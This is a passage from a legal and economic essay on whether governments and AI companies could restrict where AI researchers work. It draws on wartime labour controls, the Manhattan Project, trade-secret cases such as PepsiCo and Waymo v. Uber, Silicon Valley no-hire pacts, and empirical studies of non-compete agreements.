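The certificates did not keep workers in their jobs very well. *Allocating Labor Supply*, another chapter of the same history, doubts that they deterred many workers who really wanted to leave. Someone whose employer refused a certificate could get fired on purpose, or try the Employment Service, which granted certificates on many grounds. In November 1943 officials turned down 4.6% of requests in San Diego, 2.3% around San Francisco Bay and 8.3% in Los Angeles. The monthly quit rate in manufacturing peaked at 6.29% in September 1943. Boeing's Seattle plant had 39,000 workers in June 1943, though it had employed 250,000 people since June 1940.

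In September 1943 the government announced stricter controls for the Pacific coast. It capped each plant's workforce, and the Employment Service sent applicants to the most urgent plants first. All men in Los Angeles and all workers in Seattle had to find jobs through approved channels. Turnover fell for the season, then rose again to about its old level. *Allocating Labor Supply* allows that the controls may have kept it from going higher. Although the controls did not keep workers in their jobs for long, they did steer more people towards urgent work.

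A hiring control on AI researchers would not necessarily fail in the same way. The commission dealt with millions of workers and thousands of employers, and its officials approved nearly every request. A government that had to watch a few dozen laboratories could check every hire. It might not refuse many of them, though, because each refusal would mean opposing both a well-known scientist and a company with good lobbyists.

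### National service, and the draft as a threat

From 1942, the War and Navy Departments supported a national service law under which the government could order civilians into essential work. Both the business and the union members of the commission's advisory committee opposed it, and weeks of discussion did not change their minds. The heads of the two main union federations publicly opposed it in October 1942, and Roosevelt decided in November not to pursue it.

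Senator Austin and Representative Wadsworth introduced a bill the following February, but it never got out of committee. Roosevelt changed his mind and asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944. An amended bill would have made men from 18 to 65 and many women liable for service. It failed too, and the government gave up on the idea in April 1945.

Congress never passed a bill to draft civilians into factories, largely because of bad timing. In 1941 and 1942 there was no serious labour shortage, so compulsion seemed unnecessary. By the time there was one, many people believed the worst of the war was over. Factories also lost little war output, and many members of Congress saw controls on hiring as an undemocratic interference with the right to work. Because no bill passed, the Supreme Court never had to decide whether drafting civilians into factories was servitude or closer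 to the military draft.

Officials used the draft to keep younger men in essential jobs. Men in these jobs could often defer military service, and a man who lost his deferment could expect to be called up. In *Executive Order 9370*, Roosevelt (1943) allowed officials to cancel the deferments of individuals who did not comply with the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime industrial disputes. In December 1944, the Selective Service System, which ran the draft, went further and told its local boards that they could reclassify any man with an occupational deferment who left his job without their consent.

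The army agreed to take these "job-jumpers" even if they failed its physical standards. By June 1945 it had inducted about 45,000 of them. It usually put them in a camp briefly, then offered to send them back to their old jobs as members of the enlisted reserve, and few refused. Quitting was not a crime, so the government formally complied with the rule in *Pollock*, but in practice it had used its undoubted power to raise an army to put men back to work in factories.

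Britain had no constitutional equivalent of the Thirteenth Amendment, and it controlled civilian workers more directly. Under the Essential Work Order of 1941, the Minister of Labour could bring an enterprise or a class of workers under special rules. These workers generally needed an official's permission to leave and had to give at least a week's notice. In return, their employer had to guarantee a minimum wage and could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. The American certificate gave workers neither protection.

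### Los Alamos and Joseph Rotblat

The scientists who built the atomic bomb are the nearest historical parallel to AI researchers in a government-approved project. They were few and hard to replace, and they knew things that the government badly wanted to keep from its enemies. The government had also made an effort to find people like them. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, when Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission, it took charge of a National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel.

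Even so, most senior scientists on the Manhattan Project, the bomb programme, were civilians who could resign. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, at first expected to put them in uniform, but the physicists I. I. Rabi and Robert Bacher objected. Bacher took the job but told Oppenheimer to treat his acceptance as a resignation on the day the laboratory became military, which it never did.

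The draft did more to keep young men in their jobs. A scientist of military age had a deferment only as long as he did essential work, so he risked being drafted if he resigned. The army also drafted technically trained men and assigned them to the project as soldiers in its Special Engineer Detachment, and like other soldiers, they had no right to resign.

Secrecy also made leaving awkward. Guards controlled the gates at Los Alamos and censors read the mail. Scientists could not tell a prospective employer, or even most of their relatives, what they had been doing. But many would have stayed without these restrictions, because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

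Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, left after learning late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that when he asked to go home, security officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and that he was able to show that parts of it were false.

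The authorities let him go on condition that he not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He told them that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, which was also true. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters had disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

Nobody had tried to make Rotblat work, but the authorities worried about where his knowledge might go and how his example might affect the others. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, stayed on the project and turned out to be the greater danger. He worked at Los Alamos until 1946 and passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union throughout his time there. Confining him to the project had given him access to the secrets he passed on.

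### Controlling information after the war

The wartime controls on civilian workers ended in 1945. Congress then set permanent controls on nuclear information with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. Under the 1954 version of the act, this category covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category.

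The Atomic Energy Act defines restricted data unusually broadly. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under the Act's wording, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has created restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979, the government relied on the Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, though its author said he had used only unclassified sources. A federal judge granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information. The courts never made a final ruling on whether the government can treat privately developed information as secret from the start.

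The Act makes it a crime for people who have worked on the nuclear programme to pass restricted data to anyone not authorised to receive it, even after they leave. It does not forbid them to take another job. Such a ban was hardly necessary, because the 1946 Act also gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material and the plants that produced it. A bomb designer could resign but had no other lawful American employer for that skill. Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954 to let private companies run reactors under licence, though not make weapons. A law that allowed frontier AI work only in approved projects would probably restrict researchers in much the same way, by controlling the activity while leaving them free to quit.

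In 1950, at the start of the Korean War, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to perform contracts needed for national defence ahead of their other work. Congress limited this power to contracts "other than contracts of employment". A President could use it to make a chip company fill a government order before a commercial one, but not to make an engineer work for the government before anyone else. The exclusion limits only this power and would not stop Congress from passing a different law about where engineers work.

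The government can also get a promise of secrecy from its employees, and the Supreme Court enforced one severely in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, during or after his employment. He served with the agency in Vietnam, and in 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American withdrawal from Saigon, without submitting it for review.

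The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information. Six justices still ruled against Snepp, without hearing oral argument. They reasoned that he had broken a duty of trust, and that the agency needed to check for itself whether a manuscript would do harm. He had to hand over everything the book earned, and the injunction requiring him to submit future writing remained in force.

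Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens compared Snepp's promise to a non-compete and would have tested it for reasonableness in a similar way. By that standard, taking all the profits from a book that revealed no secrets was hard to justify. The majority did not apply that test, but its ruling depended heavily on national security and on the trust the CIA had placed in Snepp, so an AI company could not count on the same treatment for a clause that broad.

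Even this agreement controlled only what Snepp published. He could resign from the CIA, as he had, and work for whoever would hire him. Congress did not impose a temporary ban on former intelligence officers working for foreign governments until 2022.

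## Trade-secret suits and no-hire pacts in Silicon Valley, 1995 to 2020

California companies cannot enforce non-competes, but between 1995 and 2020 technology companies tried to keep their engineers in two other ways. They sued over trade secrets when people left, and some of the largest agreed not to recruit each other's staff.

### What the old employer has to prove

A company that sues over a trade secret must prove that the information qualifies as one and that the defendant misappropriated it. Under the federal *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, misappropriation includes disclosing or using a secret in breach of a duty to protect it, and acquiring one that the recipient knows or should know was obtained improperly. A rival that develops the same method independently has not misappropriated it, but would have trouble convincing a judge of this if it had just hired one of the inventors.

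The company must also describe its secrets precisely enough for the defendant to know what is off limits. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002), Justice Fybel reviewed 20 categories of information that a lock manufacturer wanted to protect. He rejected "information about Schlage's new products" as too broad, because it could include things the company had already made public. He also rejected documents that Schlage had shared with the retailer Home Depot, because the court had no evidence that Home Depot had promised to keep them secret. Schlage's profit margins, strategic plans and manufacturing processes did qualify. By the same standard, an AI company would have to identify something specific, such as a particular mixture of training data that it had never published, rather than simply claim "our pre-training methods".

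Employees may take their general skills with them when they change jobs. In *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, distinguished "general skills and knowledge" from "particularized plans or processes" that an employer has shared with a worker and that others in the industry do not know. The distinction helps a little when a researcher has watched an expensive training run fail. Recognizing that a run is going wrong is a skill, while the exact settings that ruined it are closer to a secret.

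### PepsiCo and the case for inevitable disclosure

Inevitable disclosure lets an employer avoid the hardest part of a trade-secret case, proving that a former employee has misused a secret or is threatening to. The idea predates *PepsiCo*. The law firm FisherBroyles (2026) describes a case in which B. F. Goodrich won an injunction against Wohlgemuth, a technical manager who had gone to a competitor, without any evidence that he had disclosed anything. *PepsiCo* became the leading case and went further by barring a former employee from taking a new job.

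William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California. He knew the company's pricing plans for 1995 and the markets where it intended to spend heavily against Gatorade, a sports drink made by Quaker Oats. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, then told PepsiCo's head of human resources that he had an offer but had not yet accepted it. He resigned two days later. Illinois law governed the dispute. PepsiCo had no non-compete with Redmond, so it could rely only on a confidentiality agreement and the state's trade-secret statute.

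The trial judge temporarily barred Redmond from starting work, but lifted the order after two days because the danger seemed speculative. After a longer hearing, the judge barred him from the job for about five and a half months, through May 1995, and permanently prohibited him from using PepsiCo's secrets.

Judge Flaum upheld the order for the Seventh Circuit. PepsiCo feared that Quaker would be able to anticipate its moves, though it did not accuse Redmond of stealing a recipe. Flaum compared PepsiCo's position to that of a coach whose player joins the opposing team, "playbook in hand", before a big game. Unless Redmond had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on what he knew when making decisions for Gatorade. He had promised to consult Quaker's lawyers if a conflict arose, but the trial judge did not trust him, and there was no practical way to verify that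 he was keeping his promise.

That distrust mattered to the result. The Seventh Circuit had held in 1987 that taking a similar job at a competitor is not enough by itself, and Flaum stood by that decision. He also admitted that Redmond might only have been negotiating for a better offer when he misled his bosses. A researcher who is open about a move and whose new employer initially assigns them different work would therefore have a better chance than Redmond did.

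A researcher who knows which data a former employer will use for its next model is otherwise in much the same position as Redmond. The knowledge concerns plans for the coming year, and a direct rival could act on it without the former employer easily finding out.

### Why California rejected the argument

Whyte sold locks to Home Depot for Schlage so successfully that the president of Schlage's rival Kwikset complained that he "was killing my team" and hired him. Whyte accepted the job on 3 June 2000 but did not resign from Schlage until 14 June. In between, he represented Schlage at confidential meetings with Home Depot. When a court ordered him to return any secret information, he handed over a rubbish bag of shredded documents and a plastic bag of destroyed disks.

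Fybel had "serious concerns" about this evidence and agreed that the case closely resembled *PepsiCo*. But the two sides' accounts conflicted, and an appeals court had to accept the version that supported the trial judge's decision to let Whyte work. Schlage could therefore win only under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which the court rejected completely.

Its main objection was that inevitable disclosure creates a non-compete after the fact. The employee agreed to keep secrets, but a court turns that promise into a ban on taking a job. The employer gets a restriction it never paid for, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to keep people from leaving.

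This argument about bargaining is stronger in Illinois than in California, because an Illinois employer can ask for a non-compete and pay for it. Schlage could not have obtained an enforceable non-compete from Whyte at any price. Fybel suggested that it could have used a narrow non-solicitation clause, but six years later *Edwards* voided a ban on soliciting clients, so that advice now looks risky. The better reason for California's result is that a judge should not impose a restraint that section 16600 would not let the parties agree to.

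PepsiCo's argument still has some merit, because an employer that must wait for evidence of misuse may never get any. California accepts some leaks of trade secrets so that people can move between employers. Economists have since tried to measure how inevitable disclosure rulings affect workers and companies.

By Fybel's count, most jurisdictions that had considered the doctrine accepted some form of it. Dogan and Slater (2023), in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, reach a very different count because they look for the full version, in which a court blocks a worker from taking a job because misuse is inevitable, even though none has happened. They find that only a handful of states have adopted this version and only two have definitively rejected it. Most have not addressed it or have been unclear. They think this uncertainty is itself a burden, because workers in those states cannot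 know whether a move is safe.

### The limits Congress set in 2016

Until 2016, companies generally had to sue over trade secrets under state law. Stealing trade secrets had been a federal crime since 1996, but only the government could enforce that law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court. Senator Feinstein of California worried that the bill would override her state's protection for people changing jobs, so Congress added limits on injunctions.

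The provision, 18 U.S.C. 1836(b)(3)(A)(i), begins by allowing a court to forbid "actual or threatened misappropriation" on terms it considers reasonable, so an employer can seek an order before a secret has been disclosed.

The first limit is that the order may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". In a statement to the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Defend Trade Secrets Bill* (2016), Feinstein read this as a flat ban on orders that keep someone from starting a new job. The act would not allow the order against Redmond.

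A court may still place conditions on the job, such as keeping a researcher off pre-training for six months, but it must base them on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". A message offering to bring the old employer's data recipe would be such evidence. Lying about the new job, as Redmond did, is harder to classify, because a judge could infer from it that the person intends to misuse secrets.

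The last part of the provision forbids any order that would "otherwise conflict" with a state law against restraints on lawful work. Feinstein named section 16600 as the kind of law she meant. A federal judge therefore cannot use the act to give a California employer what amounts to a non-compete.

These limits apply only to orders under the federal act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), stronger remedies remain available under state law, including in states that accept inevitable disclosure. Congress did not resolve the disagreement between Illinois and California, so an employer in Illinois can still ask for an order like the one in *PepsiCo* under the Illinois statute.

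The act also protects some whistleblowers. A researcher may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection would not cover a researcher who gives a journalist details of a model they consider dangerous, or one who tells an official about a danger that involves no suspected violation.

### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

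Anthony Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving cars from 2009 until January 2016, when he left to start Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto that August for $680 million, according to Fortune (2017), and put him in charge of its self-driving programme. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber and accused Levandowski of downloading confidential files before he left, including material on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

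In May 2017, Judge William Alsup granted part of the injunction Waymo wanted in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* He found evidence that Uber had hired Levandowski when it knew, or should have known, that he had more than 14,000 confidential Waymo files. Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski from working on lidar.

Alsup did not shut down Uber's self-driving programme or order Uber to dismiss Levandowski. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2017), he found that many of the trade secrets Waymo claimed were not secret, and that Waymo was trying to own general principles of the field. *Judge orders Uber to return 'purloined' lidar files* (optics.org, 2017) quotes him describing parts of Waymo's case as "nothing more than Optics 101". An AI company that claimed a widely known way of stabilising training as a trade secret could expect a similar response.

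Waymo and Uber settled, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million at the time and promised not to use Waymo's technology, according to Engadget's *Donald Trump pardons ex-Waymo, Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski*.

Alsup had also referred the matter to federal prosecutors without being asked, which Stanford law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette called highly unusual. In 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of trade-secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one and prosecutors dropped the rest, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

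Levandowski was convicted of stealing a single document, an internal tracking file with weekly updates on the project from late 2015. He admitted that he had downloaded it to benefit himself and Uber, and that the theft had cost Google up to $1.5 million. The file was a progress report, closer to PepsiCo's business plans than to a sensor design, and an AI researcher could easily have a similar one on a laptop.

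In August 2020, Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution to Waymo. He called the offence "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". The pandemic delayed Levandowski's prison term, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before it began. A pardon covers only federal offences, so it did not cancel the $179 million that a court had ordered him to pay Google in a separate contract dispute.

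Waymo and the prosecutors could both prove the downloads, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen to a researcher who leaves with only what they remember, particularly in California. AI companies have also brought trade-secret suits since 2025.

### Agreements not to recruit each other's staff

A trade-secret suit comes after someone has decided to leave. A no-hire pact works earlier, by keeping the better offer from arriving.

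In September 2010, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. It alleged that senior executives at pairs of these companies had agreed not to "cold call" each other's employees, meaning that neither company would approach the other's staff about a job unless they had applied. Apple and Adobe had such a pact by May 2005, and Apple and Google had one by 2006. Apple later made one with Pixar, and Google made one with Intel. Google also promised not to approach Intuit's staff, but the complaint did not allege that Intuit made a similar promise.

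The companies left plenty of evidence of their no-hire agreements. Apple kept a "Do Not Call List", Google recorded some of its agreements in a hiring manual, and Pixar's executives told their human resources staff to keep a paper trail.

These pacts were weaker than a full no-hire agreement. An Apple engineer could still apply to Google, and Google could hire them under the pact as the department described it. But skilled people who are not looking for work often learn what they could earn elsewhere only when a recruiter calls. Without those calls, an employer has less reason to raise their pay.

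In its complaint, the Department of Justice called the pacts illegal per se under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, according to Mondaq. A court condemns per se violations without asking whether they did more harm than good. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the claim in that case. The settlement barred them for five years from making any agreement that kept a company from competing for employees, whether by cold calling or otherwise. Lucasfilm accepted a related settlement with the department over its pact with Pixar.

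The government's settlement did not compensate the workers, who brought a class action. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled it for $415 million, and a federal judge approved the settlement in 2015. The amount was about 0.4% of the four companies' combined 2009 revenue.

A pact among AI companies not to hire each other's researchers would be subject to the same law. The Sherman Act covers competition for workers as well as for customers, which is why Apple and Pixar could break it without selling similar products. AI companies bid heavily for a small pool of researchers, so a no-hire pact would remove a great deal of competition. It would also be more restrictive than the promises not to cold call. In California, the researchers could also argue that section 16600, as amended in 2024, voids the pact.

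The companies probably could not defend their pact by arguing that it was meant to slow a dangerous race or keep hazardous knowledge from spreading. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and left any exceptions to Congress.

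A narrower agreement could be lawful if it supports a genuine joint project. In 2010 the department objected to the pacts partly because they had no limit on job, place or time, which made them broader than any collaboration needed. If two AI companies lent each other ten engineers to test a model for dangerous abilities, a promise not to recruit those ten until the work was finished would be much easier to defend than one covering everybody at both companies.

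A company may also decide on its own to stop recruiting from a rival, since a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. But it could not legally have any understanding that the rival would do the same, so it would give up good candidates while its own researchers kept getting recruiting calls.

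## What studies of non-competes have measured, 1999 to 2026

Since the late 1990s, economists and legal scholars have studied whether non-competes keep people in their jobs, and whether companies and regions gain or lose as a result. Much of this research grew out of an argument about Silicon Valley.

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. Other writers had attributed the Valley's success to its culture. Gilson, a law professor, thought California's section 16600 had produced that culture. Engineers in California could leave for a competitor or a start-up, taking what they had learned. Massachusetts companies could enforce non-competes, which discouraged such moves. Gilson considered California's advantage a historical accident, because the state had adopted its rule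 during a rush of law-making.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested whether people in Silicon Valley changed jobs more often, using data on 20 large metropolitan areas from a monthly government household survey. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters outside California. That fits Gilson's argument, but Fallick and colleagues warned that they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible, since local culture could explain the same pattern.

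Barnett and Sichelman (2020), in *The Case for Noncompetes*, reject Gilson's account. They argue that differences in state law cannot explain why Silicon Valley pulled ahead of Boston, and that the best-known studies do not show that non-competes reduce job changes or innovation. They would keep the ordinary reasonableness test, which lets judges weigh the harm of enforcing a bad clause against the harm of voiding a useful one.

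A ban on non-competes is not enough to create a Silicon Valley. Alaska, North Dakota, Oklahoma and West Virginia also refused to enforce non-competes for decades, and none of them became a centre of the computer industry. California's ban was about a century old before Silicon Valley became famous. But the ban may have helped a region that had other advantages. Comparing two regions cannot settle whether it did, because they differ in too many ways besides their law.

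### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan provides a better test because it changed its law for unrelated reasons. Non-competes had been void there since 1905, but in March 1985 a general reform of the state's antitrust law repealed the old statute, and the ban with it. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes as a reason for the bill. A Michigan lawyer later recalled, "We backed our way into it." In 1987 the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable, but it did not restore the ban.

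Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to reconstruct inventors' careers. A patent usually names the inventor's employer, so two successive patents with different owners suggest that the inventor changed jobs. They followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform, either in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They compared the change in job mobility in Michigan with the change in the other states over the same period, so that national trends would largely cancel out.

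Outside the car industry, the rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers fell by 19.8% relative to the other states. The rate was a further 12.4% lower for specialists whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in one technical field than average. Marx and colleagues explain this by comparing a C++ programmer, who can find work at a company that does not compete with the old one, with a speech recognition scientist, whose likely employers are mostly competitors. Like the scientist, a researcher who trains large language models would mostly be choosing among competitors of their old employer.

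Michigan inventors' job mobility levelled off in the 1980s while it kept rising elsewhere. The 19.8% is therefore not a fall from Michigan's earlier rate, and it depends on how well the other states show what would have happened in Michigan without the reform. Those states include California, where the technology industry was growing quickly. Marx and colleagues controlled for the troubles of the car industry, but they could not control for everything else happening in California. Patent records also leave out inventors who move and never patent again, and they do not show whether an inventor quit or lost the job.

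The lawyer who described the accident rated the enforceability of Michigan non-competes at 1 out of 10 before the reform, 8 immediately afterwards, and between 4 and 6 once judges had tired of them. He said employers had also become less keen on non-competes, because the clauses that helped them keep their own staff made it harder to hire from other companies.

Some inventors responded by leaving Michigan. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) tracked inventors who changed employers and moved to another state that did not enforce non-competes. After the reform, the share of Michigan patents that recorded such a move rose from 0.24% to 0.32%, while the share in the comparison states fell from 0.20% to 0.13%.

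Marx and colleagues found that the best inventors, judged by how often later patents had cited their early work, were more likely to leave. Relative to the comparison states, the risk of leaving rose by 187% among the more cited half of inventors and by 46% among the rest. Part of each increase came from a fall in departures from two of the comparison states, California and Connecticut. Without those two states, the increases were 76% and 25%.

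The researchers ran several checks to see whether people were leaving Michigan only because its economy was declining. They found no similar exodus from Ohio, which had comparable economic troubles, and no rise in the number of inventors whose own employers transferred them out of Michigan. Moves from Michigan to states that did enforce non-competes fell. These checks make it fairly convincing that the law pushed some inventors out. The size of the effect is much less certain, because only about one patent in 500 in the main sample recorded a move of this kind, or roughly 50 moves.

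The same paper describes an engineer at an internet-search company in New York who accepted a job at a competitor's office nearby. His old employer threatened to sue, so the competitor moved the job to its California office. He said the non-compete was the only reason he worked in California. An AI company with offices in both states could move a recruit's job to California in the same way today, although the injunction against Michael Hermalyn in the DraftKings case shows that this does not always work.

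### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction in July 2015, when it banned non-competes for employees of technology businesses, defined as companies that earn most of their income from software or information technology. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) estimated the ban's effects using government records of employment and pay from 2013 to early 2017. Their preferred estimate compares Hawaii's technology workers both with other workers in Hawaii and with technology workers in other states.

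Hawaii's ban on non-competes for technology workers raised the share who left their jobs each quarter from 9.1% by about one percentage point, or 11%. Monthly pay rose by 4.2% for new hires but only 0.7% on average for all technology workers. Balasubramanian and colleagues expected that difference, because the ban covered only new contracts and employers seldom renegotiate pay with existing staff.

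The jump in departures within a year is a little puzzling because the law applied only to new contracts, and most people already in technology jobs still had their earlier non-competes. Perhaps workers did not know that their old clauses survived, or perhaps something else happened in a small industry in a small state. The records count everyone who left a job, including people who lost theirs or went to work in another field. The law also voided non-solicitation clauses, so the estimate combines the effects of both changes.

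Hawaii's ban raised departures by about 12% and new hires' pay by more than 5% in the first year, but by only about 7% and less than 2% after that. The estimated rise in departures also depends on the comparison group. It was nearly 14% relative to similar industries in Hawaii, but only 3% relative to all other industries there.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also followed workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that did not enforce non-competes. Some of the objections to Gilson's comparison of states apply here too, although using other workers in each state as a benchmark removes many of the differences between states.

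The Hawaii study compares its result with the published 2009 version of the first Michigan study, for which it gives an effect of 15.4%. The January 2008 draft of the Michigan study had 19.8%. It is reassuring that the Hawaii and Michigan estimates are as close as they are, because the two states changed their laws in opposite directions 30 years apart and economists measured job changes there in quite different ways. Neither estimate suggests that non-competes stop most moves.

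### Clauses that work without a court

About one in five people in the American labour force had a non-compete in 2014, according to Starr (2019). Balasubramanian and colleagues, citing a survey by Starr, Prescott and Bishara, report that technology workers were more likely to sign non-competes than people in any other occupation.

Workers often see a non-compete too late to bargain over it. In about 70% of cases in a 2009 survey of engineers by Marx, the company had asked for a non-compete only after the engineer accepted the job. Marx also interviewed people who had left their industry when they changed jobs. A legal threat had prompted only one of these moves, and it never led to a lawsuit. Counting court cases would therefore miss most of the effects of non-competes.

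*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses*, a 2016 article in the Journal of Regional Science, found that technical professionals in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after 1985, and that those who switched earned less, probably because their skills were worth less in the new industry. A language-model researcher who spent a year forecasting demand for a supermarket would have the same problem, though one with enough savings could take the year off instead.

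Starr, Prescott and Bishara concluded in 2020 that non-competes also affect people in states where they are void. Prescott and Starr later found that workers in California generally do not know that the state's courts will not enforce them. Surveys like these leave some doubt about cause and effect, because companies that use non-competes differ from those that do not, and the people who agree to them may also differ from those who do not.

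In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) avoided that problem by assigning non-competes at random. Working with a finance company, they made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The job was to screen CVs for up to one paid hour, and it gave the recruiters access to confidential information about the company's candidates and pay. Every contract included a confidentiality agreement. Some also had a non-compete, either on page seven, where the company would normally put it, or on the first page with a separate signature. A competitor of the company then offered the recruiters work, giving them a chance to reveal what they had learned.

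Few people noticed the non-compete when it was on page seven of the contract. Half of those who opened that version spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page, and the group accepted the job about as often as people whose contract had no non-compete. When the clause was prominent, acceptances fell by 15%, as much as if the company had cut pay by $12 an hour. Offering more money did not make people more willing to accept a non-compete.

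At first the non-compete clause had no detectable effect on whether recruiters went to work for the competitor. After the company sent departing recruiters a message reminding them of their obligations, moves to the competitor fell by 36% among recruiters with the prominent clause and 52% among those with the hidden one. The clauses reduced moves even in states that do not enforce them. The paper's abstract gives the same percentages as the increase in moves from removing a non-compete, which would be a smaller effect, since a 52% increase from removing the clause is the same as a 34% decrease from adding it.

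The reminder is the part of this experiment most relevant to an AI company, because it costs almost nothing to send and seems to work even where the non-compete is void. California's 2024 laws therefore address the right problem by letting workers sue over attempts to enforce a void non-compete. A star researcher's lawyer will read the contract and know whether the reminder has legal force, but a junior engineer at the same company may have no lawyer.

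Cowgill and colleagues also found no sign that removing the non-compete made the recruiters reveal more secrets to the competitor, and they could rule out even small increases. This finding counts against employers' main argument in court, which is that confidentiality agreements are not enough without non-competes. But the recruiters had worked for an hour and knew little of value to a competitor. A researcher who knows how a leading model was trained has far more to reveal, and may use some of it without meaning to.

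### Investment, innovation and pay

The economic argument for non-competes is that a company will spend less on training and research if its employees can take the results to a competitor. PYMNTS's *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* reports that companies tend to invest more in training and equipment where non-competes are easier to enforce, although most studies of enforcement also find lower wages and fewer job changes.

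*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined changes in state law across the country. When non-competes became easier to enforce, companies spent more on research and development but produced fewer patents. Inventors changed jobs less often, and knowledge seems to have spread more slowly between companies as a result.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that there was a real loss of innovation. They had considered whether patents fell only because companies were keeping more inventions secret, since non-competes make secrets easier to protect. Their conclusion is harder to apply to AI companies, which protect many of their most valuable methods by secrecy, so a patent count would not show whether those companies were discovering more or less.

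Economists writing in ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, report larger effects. Five years after a typical increase in enforceability, the share of inventors changing employers had fallen by 31% overall and by 64% at venture-backed companies. Established companies, which the law was supposed to help, also patented less. One explanation is that they could keep their own inventors but found it harder to hire new ones with fresh ideas.

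The evidence on start-ups is less consistent. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement reduced the number of new businesses, while the ProMarket article reports little evidence of a significant overall decline. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming describe an earlier study of biotechnology, which found that proportionally more new companies appeared in states that refused to enforce non-competes. According to a brief from EIG, an American policy group, opponents attacked much of this research when the FTC proposed its national ban and forecast its effects.

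Some well-paid workers may even benefit from non-competes. Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn (2026), in *The Impact of Noncompetes on Wages and Job Tenure*, followed individual Americans over several years and found that after signing a non-compete, highly educated workers had faster wage growth, while less educated workers had slower growth. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with non-competes earned more in states that enforced them vigorously. Studies of chief executives have produced conflicting results. Non-competes do not necessarily cause the raises, because employers may give them to people whose pay they already expect to raise. Cowgill and colleagues found no such benefit when they assigned the clauses at random, but the workers they studied were recruiters on very short contracts.

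Gopal, Li and Rawling (2026), in *Noncompete Agreements and Bargaining Power*, offer a theory that fits star researchers better. In their model, a company that can enforce a non-compete pays for training that is useful across its industry, unless the worker has enough bargaining power to capture most of the gain when they later negotiate wages. In that case, the company will not pay for the training with or without the clause. A researcher with offers from three laboratories has roughly that much bargaining power. Under this theory, a non-compete would do little to encourage an AI company to train its star researchers, though it might do more to encourage it to train new graduates.

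Inevitable disclosure is harder to study than Michigan's reform or Hawaii's ban. To compare job changes before and after a state accepted the doctrine, an economist has to decide when, or whether, it did so. Justice Fybel's count of the states that accept it differs greatly from Dogan and Slater's, so the same state can be classified either way. Such errors tend to make a real effect look smaller.

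The inevitable disclosure doctrine probably deters fewer people than non-competes do, because most workers don't know trade secrets that would support a case like PepsiCo's. AI researchers often do, so the Michigan results are a rough guide to how the doctrine might affect them in a state that followed *PepsiCo*.

### How far the results apply to AI researchers

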